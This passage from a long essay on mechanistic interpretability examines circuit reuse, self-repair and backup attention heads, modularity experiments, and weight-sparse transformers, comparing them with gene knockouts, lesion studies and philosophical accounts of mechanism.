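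Merullo and colleagues then intervened on the colour task, where the three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours and were slightly unhelpful. The researchers forced these heads and a negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, without introducing new errors. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

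The researchers had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong colours, which makes the gain in accuracy less impressive. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to wrong answers would help whether or not the two tasks share a circuit. The inhibition heads provide better evidence, since they act mainly through the mover heads. After the intervention, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the Mary-and-John circuit.

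Merullo and colleagues found that the two tasks shared fewer heads in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of GPT-2 XL's top heads for the Mary-and-John task also act as mover heads in the colour task, where they matter less. This fits Elhelo and Geva's finding that many more heads can copy names than actually copy them on any one task. Ordinary models seem to reuse the operation of copying a selected word, but not always the same heads.

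None of this tests self-repair. Path patching holds the other heads at their original outputs, so they had no chance to compensate.

### Stable algorithms and changing heads

The same distinction between an operation and the heads that carry it out appears within a single model as it trains. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) covers four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At many points during training, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

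Individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one after 30 billion. Successor heads promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Late in training, the main successor head lost this ability as another head gained more of it. The model's performance stayed roughly the same.

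To find out whether the algorithm also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues measured three links in the Mary-and-John circuit: from the heads that detect repetition to the S-inhibition heads, from those to the name movers, and from the name movers and copy suppression heads to the output. The score for each link was

score = (effect of ablating the heads in the link / effect of ablating everything that could act at that point) × 100%

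The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last link. They didn't shift dramatically when heads changed roles, and they were also high in models of different sizes. But the circuits differed in some ways. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads in its circuit. The copy suppression heads in Pythia help with the task by suppressing the wrong name, while those in GPT-2 small suppress the right one.

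Tigges and colleagues selected the heads afresh at each point in training, keeping only those that passed a test for the role and helped the model's performance, so their method would find the new heads that filled a role when the old ones dropped out. The scores could still have been low if these heads had accounted for little of the behaviour, so the result is good evidence that the algorithm's outline is stable. It is also evidence against treating particular heads as permanent parts. The stability that Bayat Makou and colleagues found within a finished model is more literal, since its copying circuits share a core of the same connections.

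Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep performance steady as heads change, but they didn't test this. McGrath and colleagues had this kind of damage in mind, where a head stops doing its job in the middle of training, when they proposed "natural dropout". But training also changes the other heads' weights, so they could learn the job gradually without any self-repair.

### Separation without reuse

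Even if different heads can fill the same role, the role might still be an independent part of the network. To test this, researchers can remove the parts that do one job and check whether the network can still do another. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this with individual weights. They trained a network, froze its weights, and learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for one job. They then inverted the mask to remove exactly those weights.

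In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues had networks compute two sums, a + b and c + d, from separate inputs and give the results at separate outputs. They tested a feedforward network, which passes information through its layers once, and an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps and can use the same weights at each step.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
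|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | None | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |

The LSTM's two sums are almost completely independent. Each depends on its own weights, and the other weights don't take over when those are removed. But the sums are separable only because the network learned addition twice, so evidence for independence can also be evidence against reuse.

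Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because the network would have to send both pairs of numbers to the same adder and the results to different places. Ordinary weights can't easily route information without also transforming it. In another experiment, networks learned a series of image tasks that could have shared most of their weights, but the tasks shared few weights until the networks ran out of free ones. This resembles the spare induction heads that Singh and colleagues found in small transformers.

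A transformer that Csordás and colleagues trained to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions also had weights for particular combinations of words. When they kept only the weights needed for some of the commands, the model did badly on others that follow the same rules, although the full model could handle them. This happened even though attention might make reuse easier, since it routes information and applies the same weights at every position.

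Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, object that this experiment didn't look for the weights behind a single step, such as "repeat". They therefore studied tasks made of two steps. In one task, a network was given four images and had to pick the odd one out. Three showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke one of these conditions. They found a subnetwork for each condition, removed it, and checked whether the network could still judge the other condition.

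A subnetwork that handled one part of a task could often be separated from the rest of the network, both in image classifiers and in a small BERT model that did similar tasks with grammar. The evidence was mixed for some tasks. One network used a small, separable subnetwork to judge whether shapes were in contact, but the weights it used to judge the number of shapes were more spread out. Three of the patterns were no clearer than those in networks with random weights.

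The rest of the network could have compensated for the removal in these tests, but accuracy on the missing step fell, so it did not compensate fully. However, Lepori and colleagues trained without dropout because dropout makes networks more robust to losing subnetworks, so networks trained with dropout may be less separable. In larger language models, the closest evidence for independent parts is Rushing and Nanda's informal observation that induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair.

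### Combining circuits

Composition needs a test in the other direction, where researchers put parts together and see whether the result does what they would expect. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols, then found a circuit of neurons for each of ten operations. For the string A B C, four of these operations work as follows:

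| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C |
| Echo | A B C C |
| Repeat | A B C A B C |
| Reverse | C B A |

The circuits for echo and repeat could also copy strings, but the copy circuit couldn't repeat them, even though repeating a string only means copying it twice. Most of the copy circuit's neurons also belonged to the other circuits. We would expect this if the model reused a copying part, but some of the overlap could be due to chance because the circuits are large, with the largest keeping 39% of the model's neuron activations.

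Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform the echo operation, but a circuit with the neurons of both performed it with 78% accuracy. Merging the circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols gave 33% accuracy on a third operation, moving the first symbol to the end.

These results show that a merged circuit can do something new, but they aren't clear evidence of composition. Repeating a string and then reversing it doesn't produce an echo. The whole model had also learned to echo and was prompted to do so, so adding neurons from a second circuit may have restored enough of the model's own echo mechanism. Adding the same number of random neurons would be a useful control.

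The merged circuits also lost abilities. The reverse circuit alone reversed strings with 96% accuracy, but merging it with the swap circuit cut accuracy to 45%, even though the merged circuit kept every neuron of the reverse circuit. If the circuits combined cleanly, adding one shouldn't disrupt the other. The ablation may partly explain the drop, since neurons outside the merged circuit were set to their average activations on the swap task. Mondorf and colleagues didn't test self-repair, and they acknowledge that their search doesn't guarantee complete circuits, so it could have missed backup parts.

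### Networks trained to have simple circuits

Nothing in the training of these networks directly rewarded separate parts. Researchers can add such a reward. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each neuron a position in space and penalised long connections:

loss = prediction error + λ · (sum of each connection's length × the size of its weight)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They also swapped neurons within a layer when this shortened the connections. When a small network had to compute two unrelated formulas, it split into two visibly separate modules. The cost was low on simple tasks, with accuracy on handwritten digits falling from 98.5% to 98.0%.

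Visible modules aren't always independent, though. A network trained in this way to add numbers modulo 59 developed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. A majority vote should usually survive the loss of one voter, so this result doesn't fit well with Liu and colleagues' comparison of the modules to voters whose majority corrects errors. The modules seem to depend on each other, and the rest of the network didn't make up for the loss of one.

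At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied a stronger constraint to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

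For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target accuracy when they fixed all activations outside it at their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. These circuits consist of the model's own neurons and weights, whereas attribution graphs describe a replacement for the model's MLPs.

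One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. Two neurons in an early MLP detect that there is a quotation mark and which kind it is. A later attention head uses the detection signal to find the opening mark, then copies the information about its kind to the end of the string. These components also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even in this small circuit, most of their connections are for something other than this task.

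The circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity. They worked when all other activations were fixed at their averages, and removing only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance. The rest of the model therefore had no complete backup, but Gao and colleagues did not measure partial self-repair. The sufficiency test was also fairly lenient. The researchers adjusted the scale and offset of each circuit's logits after pruning, and in early experiments circuits did much worse when the replacement activations came from other text instead of an average.

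Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict an error in the intact model. The model determines whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. They expected a long list to dilute this signal and make the model use too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they use a similar mechanism.

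The bracket circuit also contains redundancy, despite the model's extreme sparsity. Attention layers 2 and 3 both write the nesting depth to the same place, and one head in layer 3 does essentially the same calculation as layer 2. When Gao and colleagues set layer 3's contribution to zero, the model's loss on ordinary code rose by 0.004. When they replaced it with a rescaled copy of layer 2's contribution, the loss rose by only 0.0007. They therefore left layer 3 out of the circuit and strengthened layer 2 to make up for it. This makes the diagram simpler but hides a possible backup, since the layer 3 head might keep working if layer 2 were gone.

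The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. For a fixed model size, making the weights sparser gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. Making the models wider improves both simplicity and predictions, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

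To connect these results to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. These experiments show that the dense model represents similar information, but not that it has an equally small circuit for using it.

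*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work from circuits to single weights. Many of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, but the same wasn't true of dense models, including Pythia-70M. So far, the evidence from sparse models mostly shows that researchers can make a network with simple parts, with substantial tradeoffs, not that ordinary networks already have them.

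### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in a model that already exists. Two versions appeared in 2025, Braun and colleagues' attribution-based parameter decomposition and Bushnaq and colleagues' stochastic parameter decomposition. Both write the model's weights as a sum,

W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ

and look for simple parts such that each input needs only a few of them.

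These parts don't have to match neurons or heads. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers, x and y, unchanged, and that in practice y always equals either x or −x. One can split the layer's weights into W₁, which outputs (x + y)/2 twice, and W₂, which outputs (x − y)/2 and (y − x)/2.

| Input | Output of W₁ | Output of W₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

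Each input needs only one of these parts, but it would need both if each of the two neurons were treated as a part. A model could therefore have discrete parts that researchers would miss by ablating neurons or heads, so some of the evidence against discrete decomposition might only show that researchers used the wrong units.

Researchers demonstrated the 2025 methods mainly on toy networks with known mechanisms. These demonstrations can show that a method finds parts where they exist, but not that language models have such parts. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* still treated finding an interpretable way to divide up the weights of dense models as an unsolved problem.

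Even a successful decomposition wouldn't show whether a network can repair itself. These methods check that the parts an input doesn't need can be removed without changing the output. A backup that contributes nothing in the intact model would count as unneeded, so the decomposition wouldn't show that it could take over if another part were removed.

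## What damage tolerance shows about structure

Geneticists often study what a gene does by disabling it and looking for a change in the animal. Disabling a backup gene may cause no visible change, so the lack of a change doesn't show that the gene does nothing. Similarly, a harmless ablation doesn't show that a network has no part for the function in question. Biologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have argued for decades about when one can infer a lack of function from a lack of effect.

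### Genes that seem to do nothing

To make a knockout mouse, researchers insert nonfunctional DNA into the chromosomes of embryonic stem cells, then breed the resulting animals until neither copy of the targeted gene works. According to Boone's *Robustness and Modularity*, a 2012 review counted about 8,200 mouse genes with known effects, out of roughly 25,000. About 15% of knockouts kill the animal during development. Others seem to have little or no effect. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell puts their share at about 30%, while other estimates are 10–15%.

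The gene may be inessential, or other genes may compensate for its loss. The knockout may also have an effect nobody has noticed, which seems to be common. When the German Mouse Clinic examined more than 80 knockout lines, it found previously unknown effects in 95% of them. Mice without the hormone receptor MC5-R had seemed normal in appearance, behaviour, growth and reproduction. Then researchers made them swim in a stress test and happened to see that they stayed wet for longer than normal mice. Their coats held nearly twice as much water because some of their glands didn't work properly.

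Ablation studies run the same risk when they use a single task, as Elhelo and Geva's work on name-copying heads showed.

Organisms can also compensate for lost genes. Weitzman, in *Generating robustness*, describes a 2003 study of a nearly complete set of yeast strains, each missing one gene. Deleting a gene was less often harmful if the gene had a duplicate. Knockdowns disrupt a gene's product suddenly in an otherwise normal organism, and *The neuronal migration hypothesis of dyslexia* cites evidence that they trigger compensation by other genes less often than knockouts do. By one estimate, the two methods give mismatched results in zebrafish about 80% of the time. Ablating part of a neural network is more like a knockdown, because the model's weights can't adjust to the loss, so any compensation must come from connections already built during training.

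Mitchell argues that if an animal looks normal even after researchers remove every copy of a gene, the remaining genes may have started to interact differently. In that case, the experiment doesn't show what the gene did in the intact animal, and the parts of the network are not "independently disruptable". She concludes that biology needs new methods of causal inference and new accounts of explanation. Boone thinks this conclusion is premature because researchers so often miss the effects of removing a gene. Boone adds that assuming independent parts is useful in practice, since it leads researchers to look for those effects.

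### Copies and substitutes

In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished redundancy, in which a system has several copies of the same element, from degeneracy, in which structurally different elements perform the same function. In an example from *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a boat with two engines is redundant and a boat with sails and oars is degenerate.

Degenerate elements usually overlap only in part. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, gives the example of two pathways by which cells break down glucose. Either can replace the other if necessary, though their overall effects on the cell differ. The parallel induction heads that Singh and colleagues found in small transformers are close to duplicates. GPT-2 small's name movers and their backups are more like degenerate elements. Half of the eight backup heads behave differently from name movers in the intact model, and the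 name movers have uses besides copying names.

This makes removal experiments hard to interpret, whether or not performance drops. *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* warns against assuming that a degenerate system must compensate for every loss. A boat that loses its oars on a windless day stops, even though its sails could move it on a windy one. So when Bayat Makou and colleagues removed a copying circuit and accuracy fell to zero, this didn't prove that the model had only one way to copy.

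Degeneracy is also compatible with discrete parts. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes Eve Marder's work on the pyloric rhythm, which a small network of neurons produces in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Two simulated networks with completely different ion channels and synapses fired in the same pattern, and recordings from real animals confirmed that the same rhythm can come from different underlying properties. Yet the neurons are identifiable and have stable roles, even though the channels that implement those roles vary. One neuron sets the pace together with two others, and a few more follow.

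Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that mechanisms nest inside one another, so a neuron's firing is a simple activity at one level and a mechanism at the next level down. Many solutions at one level therefore don't rule out discrete parts at another. The two Mary-and-John circuits that Chen and colleagues found might be an example, since they share most of their components but few edges.

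### Lesions in brains and in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists similarly infer that if a patient loses an ability after damage to a brain region, the region was presumably necessary for it. But the damage may have impaired something more general, such as attention, and the lost ability may just be the one that needed the most of it. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs task A but not task B, and damage to another does the reverse. A general impairment can't easily explain both patterns. The LSTM that Csordás and colleagues trained on two sums meets this standard, because removing the weights for either sum left performance on the other almost perfect.

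Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested lesioning on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Atari game console. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
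|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, so a researcher could conclude that there is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this kind of conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that only some games use. A double dissociation between two transistors would correctly show that the games depend on different hardware, but neither transistor's function would be to play a game.

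Engineers designed the chip with registers, an instruction decoder and an arithmetic unit. Yet nearly 45% of its transistors could be removed, one at a time, without affecting whether the games started. Some of them may matter later in a game or in other software. The chip therefore shows that a part can exist even when removing some of its transistors individually changes little.

Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. This is in tension with the lesson of the wet mice, because a narrow task makes it easier to see what a component contributes to that task but hides everything else the component does.

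A further complication in brains is that other regions can take over from damaged ones. Karl Lashley found that rats kept their abilities after he destroyed tissue throughout the cortex, and concluded that all neurons are equivalent. *Degeneracy and natural selection*, on the website How Emotions Are Made, calls this a mistake and attributes the result to degeneracy, in which neurons that do different things can still cover for each other. Lashley's conclusion is an early example of inferring from damage tolerance that a system lacks parts.

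### Woodward's modularity condition

For Mitchell, the trouble with some knockouts is that removing one part changes how the others work. The philosopher James Woodward has made the absence of such changes a requirement for any good description of a mechanism. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, calls a system modular if it is possible in principle to change the behaviour of one component without changing the behaviour of the others. His example is a block sliding down a ramp, with acceleration

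a = g·sin φ − μ·g·cos φ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, φ is the angle of the ramp and μ measures friction. Greasing the ramp lowers μ but leaves the gravity term alone, so anyone who knows the new μ can calculate the new acceleration. If changing one component's rule always changed another's, Woodward would take this as a sign that someone had divided the mechanism into the wrong parts.

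The rules don't have to hold everywhere. A spring, for example, pulls in proportion to how far it is stretched, but only up to a limit. Woodward's full condition, quoted in *Woodward on mechanisms* (2011), requires rules that still hold under some interventions, that one can change independently of each other, and that together show how the output would vary if the components or their inputs changed.

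Cartwright argues in *Modularity* that there can be causality without modularity. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) acknowledge that her criticism exposed gaps in their earlier argument, but they restate it rather than abandon it.

The exact wording matters for GPT-2, which uses one matrix both to encode input tokens and to score output tokens. Editing that matrix changes both relationships at once, even though both are causal. Woodward's later definition, from 2008, is less demanding. As Boone quotes it, a set of equations is modular if each equation holds under some range of interventions on its inputs, and if one can set any variable directly and disrupt only the equation that normally determines it. An experimenter can do this in GPT-2 by overwriting an activation, without changing any weights.

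### The same rule on a new input

In the invented three-component model from the beginning, removing A raised B's contribution from 0.5 to 1.2 and C's from −0.5 to −0.2. Two fixed rules would produce exactly these numbers:

B = 1.2 − 0.35·A

C = −0.2 − 0.15·A

logit = A + B + C

Ablating A changes its value from 2 to 0. The ablation overrides whatever used to determine A and leaves the other equations unchanged, so by the 2008 definition, this kind of self-repair doesn't violate modularity.

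The same holds for any ablation in a transformer, since ablation doesn't change the weights. The test is therefore fairly easy, and even a highly tangled network would pass it.

The test is more useful when researchers apply it to their own descriptions of a network. Suppose a circuit diagram shows only that B adds 0.5 to the logit. That is no longer true once A is removed, so by Woodward's standard the diagram either has the wrong parts or is missing an arrow from A to B. Adding the arrow is enough to fix this diagram, and Ahmad and colleagues' straight-line fits suggest that the same fix would work for many real components.

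It's also possible to substitute the first two equations into the third, which gives

logit = 1.0 + 0.5·A

The short equation correctly predicts the result of every ablation of A but doesn't describe the mechanism. If an experimenter sets A to 0 and also freezes B at its old value of 0.5, the full set of equations predicts a logit of 0 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The short equation makes no prediction for this case because it doesn't include B. Boone makes the same point with the parts of a mousetrap. Experiments that freeze the backup heads are valuable because they test the separate rules and not just the overall result.

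Boone's main example of robustness in biology works much like a counterweight. Purkinje cells, which are large neurons in the cerebellum, fire in rapid bursts that depend on a small net inflow of current after each spike. In 2005, Swensen and Bean used a drug to block part of the inward sodium current, and the bursts continued. The spikes became smaller and the voltage between them dropped. Potassium channels respond to voltage, so the outward potassium current, which works against the burst, fell by about half. The channels still responded to voltage in the same way, but the change in voltage made them oppose the burst less, much as GPT-2's copy suppression heads have a weaker opposing effect when the name movers are gone.

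Swensen and Bean found that a rule did change in cells from mice born without the gene for one type of sodium channel. The cells had a larger calcium current, and one of their potassium currents had become less responsive to calcium. Boone still regards the system as modular because the change was itself an effect of the knockout, but accepts that a system may be modular only over certain timescales. This defence is convincing for the drug but less so for the knockout, because if every later change in a rule counts as a mere effect, hardly anything could violate modularity.

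Ablation without further training corresponds to the drug, and retraining a damaged model corresponds to the knockout. Boone attributes much of biological robustness to feedback, but that part of the account doesn't carry over to a single pass through a transformer, where information only moves forward through the layers.

Self-repair can still mislead anyone who infers causes from effects. Boone imagines that eating fish lowers the risk of dementia through omega-3 fatty acids and raises it by the same amount through mercury, so the overall risk does not change. Methods for discovering causes from data usually assume such exact cancellations are extremely rare. Boone suggests they may be common in systems that keep a function stable.

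Modular components also don't guarantee modular functions. An experimenter can overwrite a name mover's output without changing any other head's rule, but this removes everything the head was doing, including anything unrelated to names. A head's rule may also be long. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effect of head 9.9 depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. Even if such a rule is fixed, it may do little to help someone understand the head on its own.

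### Fodor and Pylyshyn on damage

Connectionists used damage tolerance as an argument about the architecture of the mind. Brain damage rarely deletes a single memory, and performance usually declines gradually as the damage grows. Conventional computers store each item at an address and depend on a few components for crucial decisions, so a small fault can be fatal. This difference seemed to favour networks over symbolic systems as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn list damage tolerance separately from graceful degradation, by which they mean doing something reasonable when a task doesn't quite fit any known pattern. Many people also use the term for gradual decline under damage.

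Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that resistance to damage is "so obviously a matter of implementation" that it should hardly come up in a theory of cognition. A classical system needs symbols with parts and rules that operate on those parts, but it doesn't need to keep each symbol in one physical place. In the VAX, a common computer of the time, two symbols that were neighbours in an expression could be spread over many locations in memory. They add that spreading a representation over the units of a network protects it only if those units are also in physically different places.

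*Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* objects that connectionist networks tolerate damage because similar things have similar codes, not because the codes are physically spread out. Suppose "peach" is 11100 and "apricot" is 11101. If damage wipes out the last digit, the network may confuse the two, but it will still produce a fruit. With arbitrary codes, the nearest match to a damaged "peach" might be "hammer", however widely the digits were scattered.

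This objection points to better evidence, though the original argument still fails. The errors a system makes after damage can reveal how it represents things, even if the fact that it still works reveals very little. Most tests of self-repair on the Mary-and-John task can't show such errors, because they measure only the logit difference.

### A program on duplicate hardware

A small machine that computes (a + b) × c illustrates Fodor and Pylyshyn's point. An adder stores a + b in a register, r, and a multiplier then multiplies r by c. A second adder takes over if the first fails. Here a, b and c are 2, 3 and 4.

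| Intervention | r | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20 |
| First adder disabled | 5 | 20 |
| Second adder disabled | 5 | 20 |
| Both adders disabled | 0 | 0 |
| r overwritten with 7 | 7 | 28 |

The machine runs a program with two distinct steps, even though disabling either adder doesn't change the output. Addition has no single location, but the next step uses its result, r. Overwriting r shows this, because it changes the output to 7 × 4 whichever adder was working.

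Suppose a machine stores the answer to every possible problem in a table and keeps two copies of the table. It survives the loss of either copy just as well, but it has no r to overwrite. Damage tolerance is therefore not evidence for or against a compositional program.

The hydra effect is good evidence against the idea that each function belongs to one component. If a later attention layer supplies much of what an earlier one used to supply, the function isn't tied to the earlier layer. The effect doesn't show whether the model works through intermediate results that later steps combine.

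Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, takes a similar position. She counts processing as near-discrete if a small unit of the network is causally involved in handling one piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way, even if other units do the same. In one of her examples, changing a single neuron in a translation system switched the tense of a French verb from past to present. By her criterion, this neuron would still count as a unit if other neurons also carried tense.

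But a neuron that controls tense isn't yet a composed step. Fodor and Pylyshyn also require a constituent to make about the same contribution wherever it occurs, as "the girl" does in "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". The closest evidence of this in the Mary-and-John circuit is Wang and colleagues' experiment on the S-inhibition heads, in which two signals had nearly additive effects. Changing those signals is equivalent to overwriting r, and the evidence would be no weaker if several heads could each have written them.

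No one has established whether self-repair restores such intermediate signals. McGrath and colleagues measured the recovery of a logit, which is part of the model's final output. A better test would be to ablate the heads that write an intermediate signal, look for the same signal in what the later heads write, and then alter it there. If the rest of the model responded as it did to the original signal, the step would have survived the loss of the heads that normally carry it out.

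## Circuits as real units, idealizations or patterns

If a model can still carry out a step in its computation after losing the attention heads that normally perform it, it's unclear what a circuit diagram of those heads describes. The diagram might show the model's actual parts, simplify something messier, or pick out a regularity that is useful at one level of description. It might also describe nothing stable enough to explain the model. People who hold these positions can accept the same experimental results and still disagree about what a circuit has to do to count as real.

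### Explanations inside the model

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a form of realism. They hold that a network that generalises already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. Training data has regularities, and a network that does well on new cases must have captured some of them in its internal structure. They call the ideal description of that structure the "ur-explanation".

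An explanation is explanatorily faithful, in their terms, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the model's activations there. This is stricter than Wang and colleagues' measure of faithfulness, which compares only outputs. For example, a machine can compute (2 + 3) × 4 by adding first, which gives an intermediate value of 5, or by multiplying first, which gives 8 and 12. The output is 20 either way, so only the intermediate values show which method the machine uses.

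Their main argument adapts one that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made for scientific theories, which is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. They apply it twice:

1. Networks make accurate predictions about new data. This would be a miracle if their internal representations didn't correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world.
2. Suppose a researcher's explanation successfully predicts a network's activations at every layer, and interventions show that the network uses those activations as representations. This would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the network's own computation.

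The first step gives a reason to expect structure, but not small or separable pieces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which neither step establishes, since two different explanations could both be approximately right. The second step sets a high standard. They think one explanation may meet it, an account of how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113 by turning them into angles, and they acknowledge that others do worse layer by layer. They also endorse the hypothesis tests of Shi and colleagues for checking explanations. The Mary-and-John circuit failed all three of those tests, so the argument gives little support to realism about that circuit, where researchers first documented self-repair.

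A realist can respond to self-repair by arguing that backup heads are part of the model, so a complete explanation includes them and the rules they follow. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition of explanatory faithfulness covers only the model's activations on a set of inputs. If a backup is perfectly dormant on those inputs, an explanation could omit it and still match every other activation. Elsewhere they also require an explanation to match the model's causal structure, and an explanation without the backup would fail that stronger condition.

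The strongest evidence against this realism would be two equally short explanations that divide the model differently but both match every activation and the effect of every intervention. Nobody has found such a pair in a language model. The closest result is from Méloux and colleagues, who counted thousands of descriptions of a small XOR network, but some of those descriptions would fail once an experimenter set the neurons directly.

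Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, defend a less demanding view. They recommend studying trained networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a function into simpler ones, assigning each to a part, and then rebuilding the system to check the result. Their example is a circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. The researchers who found it built their own version by setting the weights by hand to match their description of the circuit, and this version responded to images much as the original did.

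Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably fail. The researchers also built the copy from their understanding rather than pruning it out of the trained model, so there is much less reason to worry that a search constructed its own circuit. However, the match doesn't show whether the original network has backups for curve detection.

Defenders of the view that neural networks can be divided into parts answer the objection that they can't by saying that the parts may be spread over many neurons, that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that better methods keep extending the range of systems researchers can decompose. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the view hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on the method. The view would still lose much of its appeal if recovery curves stayed slow for every kind of unit researchers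 tried.

### Near-decomposability and idealization

The idea that decomposability comes in degrees goes back to Herbert Simon, who called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example was a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls. The temperature within each room evens out quickly, but heat passes slowly between rooms. Someone studying one room for a short time can ignore the others, and over a longer time needs only their average temperatures.

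A single pass through a transformer has no comparable short and long run, but we can still compare how strongly its parts interact. By this standard, the line between the name movers and their backups is in the wrong place, because removing the name movers almost triples the backups' direct contribution.

A better boundary lies earlier in the circuit, between the S-inhibition heads and everything after them. Wang and colleagues summarised the influence across that boundary with two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for its identity. However the later heads affect each other, on this task they depend on the S-inhibition heads mainly through those two signals, much as the temperature of one room depends on the average temperature of the room next door. The evidence covers only one family of sentences.

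William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, in their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*, treated decomposition and localization as research strategies that can fail. Scientists assume that a system has separable parts, assign functions to them, and learn from their mistakes when the parts turn out to interact. On this view, self-repair is an ordinary discovery. Researchers had located the moving of names too narrowly, in three heads, and they learned where to look next when their prediction failed.

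The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists can't study a brain without simplifying it, so the success of a simple model doesn't prove that the brain is simple. Circuit studies also simplify a great deal from the start. They typically test one type of sentence, use one score, and average over many prompts, and all of these choices can make a network look simpler than it is.

The best argument for treating circuits as idealizations is that false assumptions work well elsewhere in science. Physicists ignore friction when they study motion, for example, and their equations are still useful. But idealizations can be temporary or permanent. In the temporary kind, which philosophers call Galilean, a scientist introduces a false assumption to make a problem manageable and removes it later.

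Several simplifications in circuit research are of this kind. A diagram with no arrow from the name movers to the copy suppression head is wrong, but researchers can add the arrow and measure its strength. Researchers building attribution graphs at first took attention patterns as given, and Kamath and colleagues later explained some of them. Gao and colleagues left a redundant head out of their bracket circuit, but they knew which head it was and roughly how much omitting it reduced performance.

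Other simplifications may be impossible to remove without losing the short explanation. For example, Rushing and Nanda found that the neurons that compensate for a head vary from prompt to prompt. A researcher could add the neurons that matter for one set of prompts and then need different ones for the next. If the list of corrections keeps growing with the number of prompts, the circuit is a summary of average behaviour, and adding detail will not make it exact.

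One can tell the two kinds apart by correcting a circuit on some prompts and checking whether the same corrections help on new prompts or under new kinds of damage. Adding the backup heads was only a partial success by this test, since it hardly reduced the Mary-and-John circuit's worst failures.

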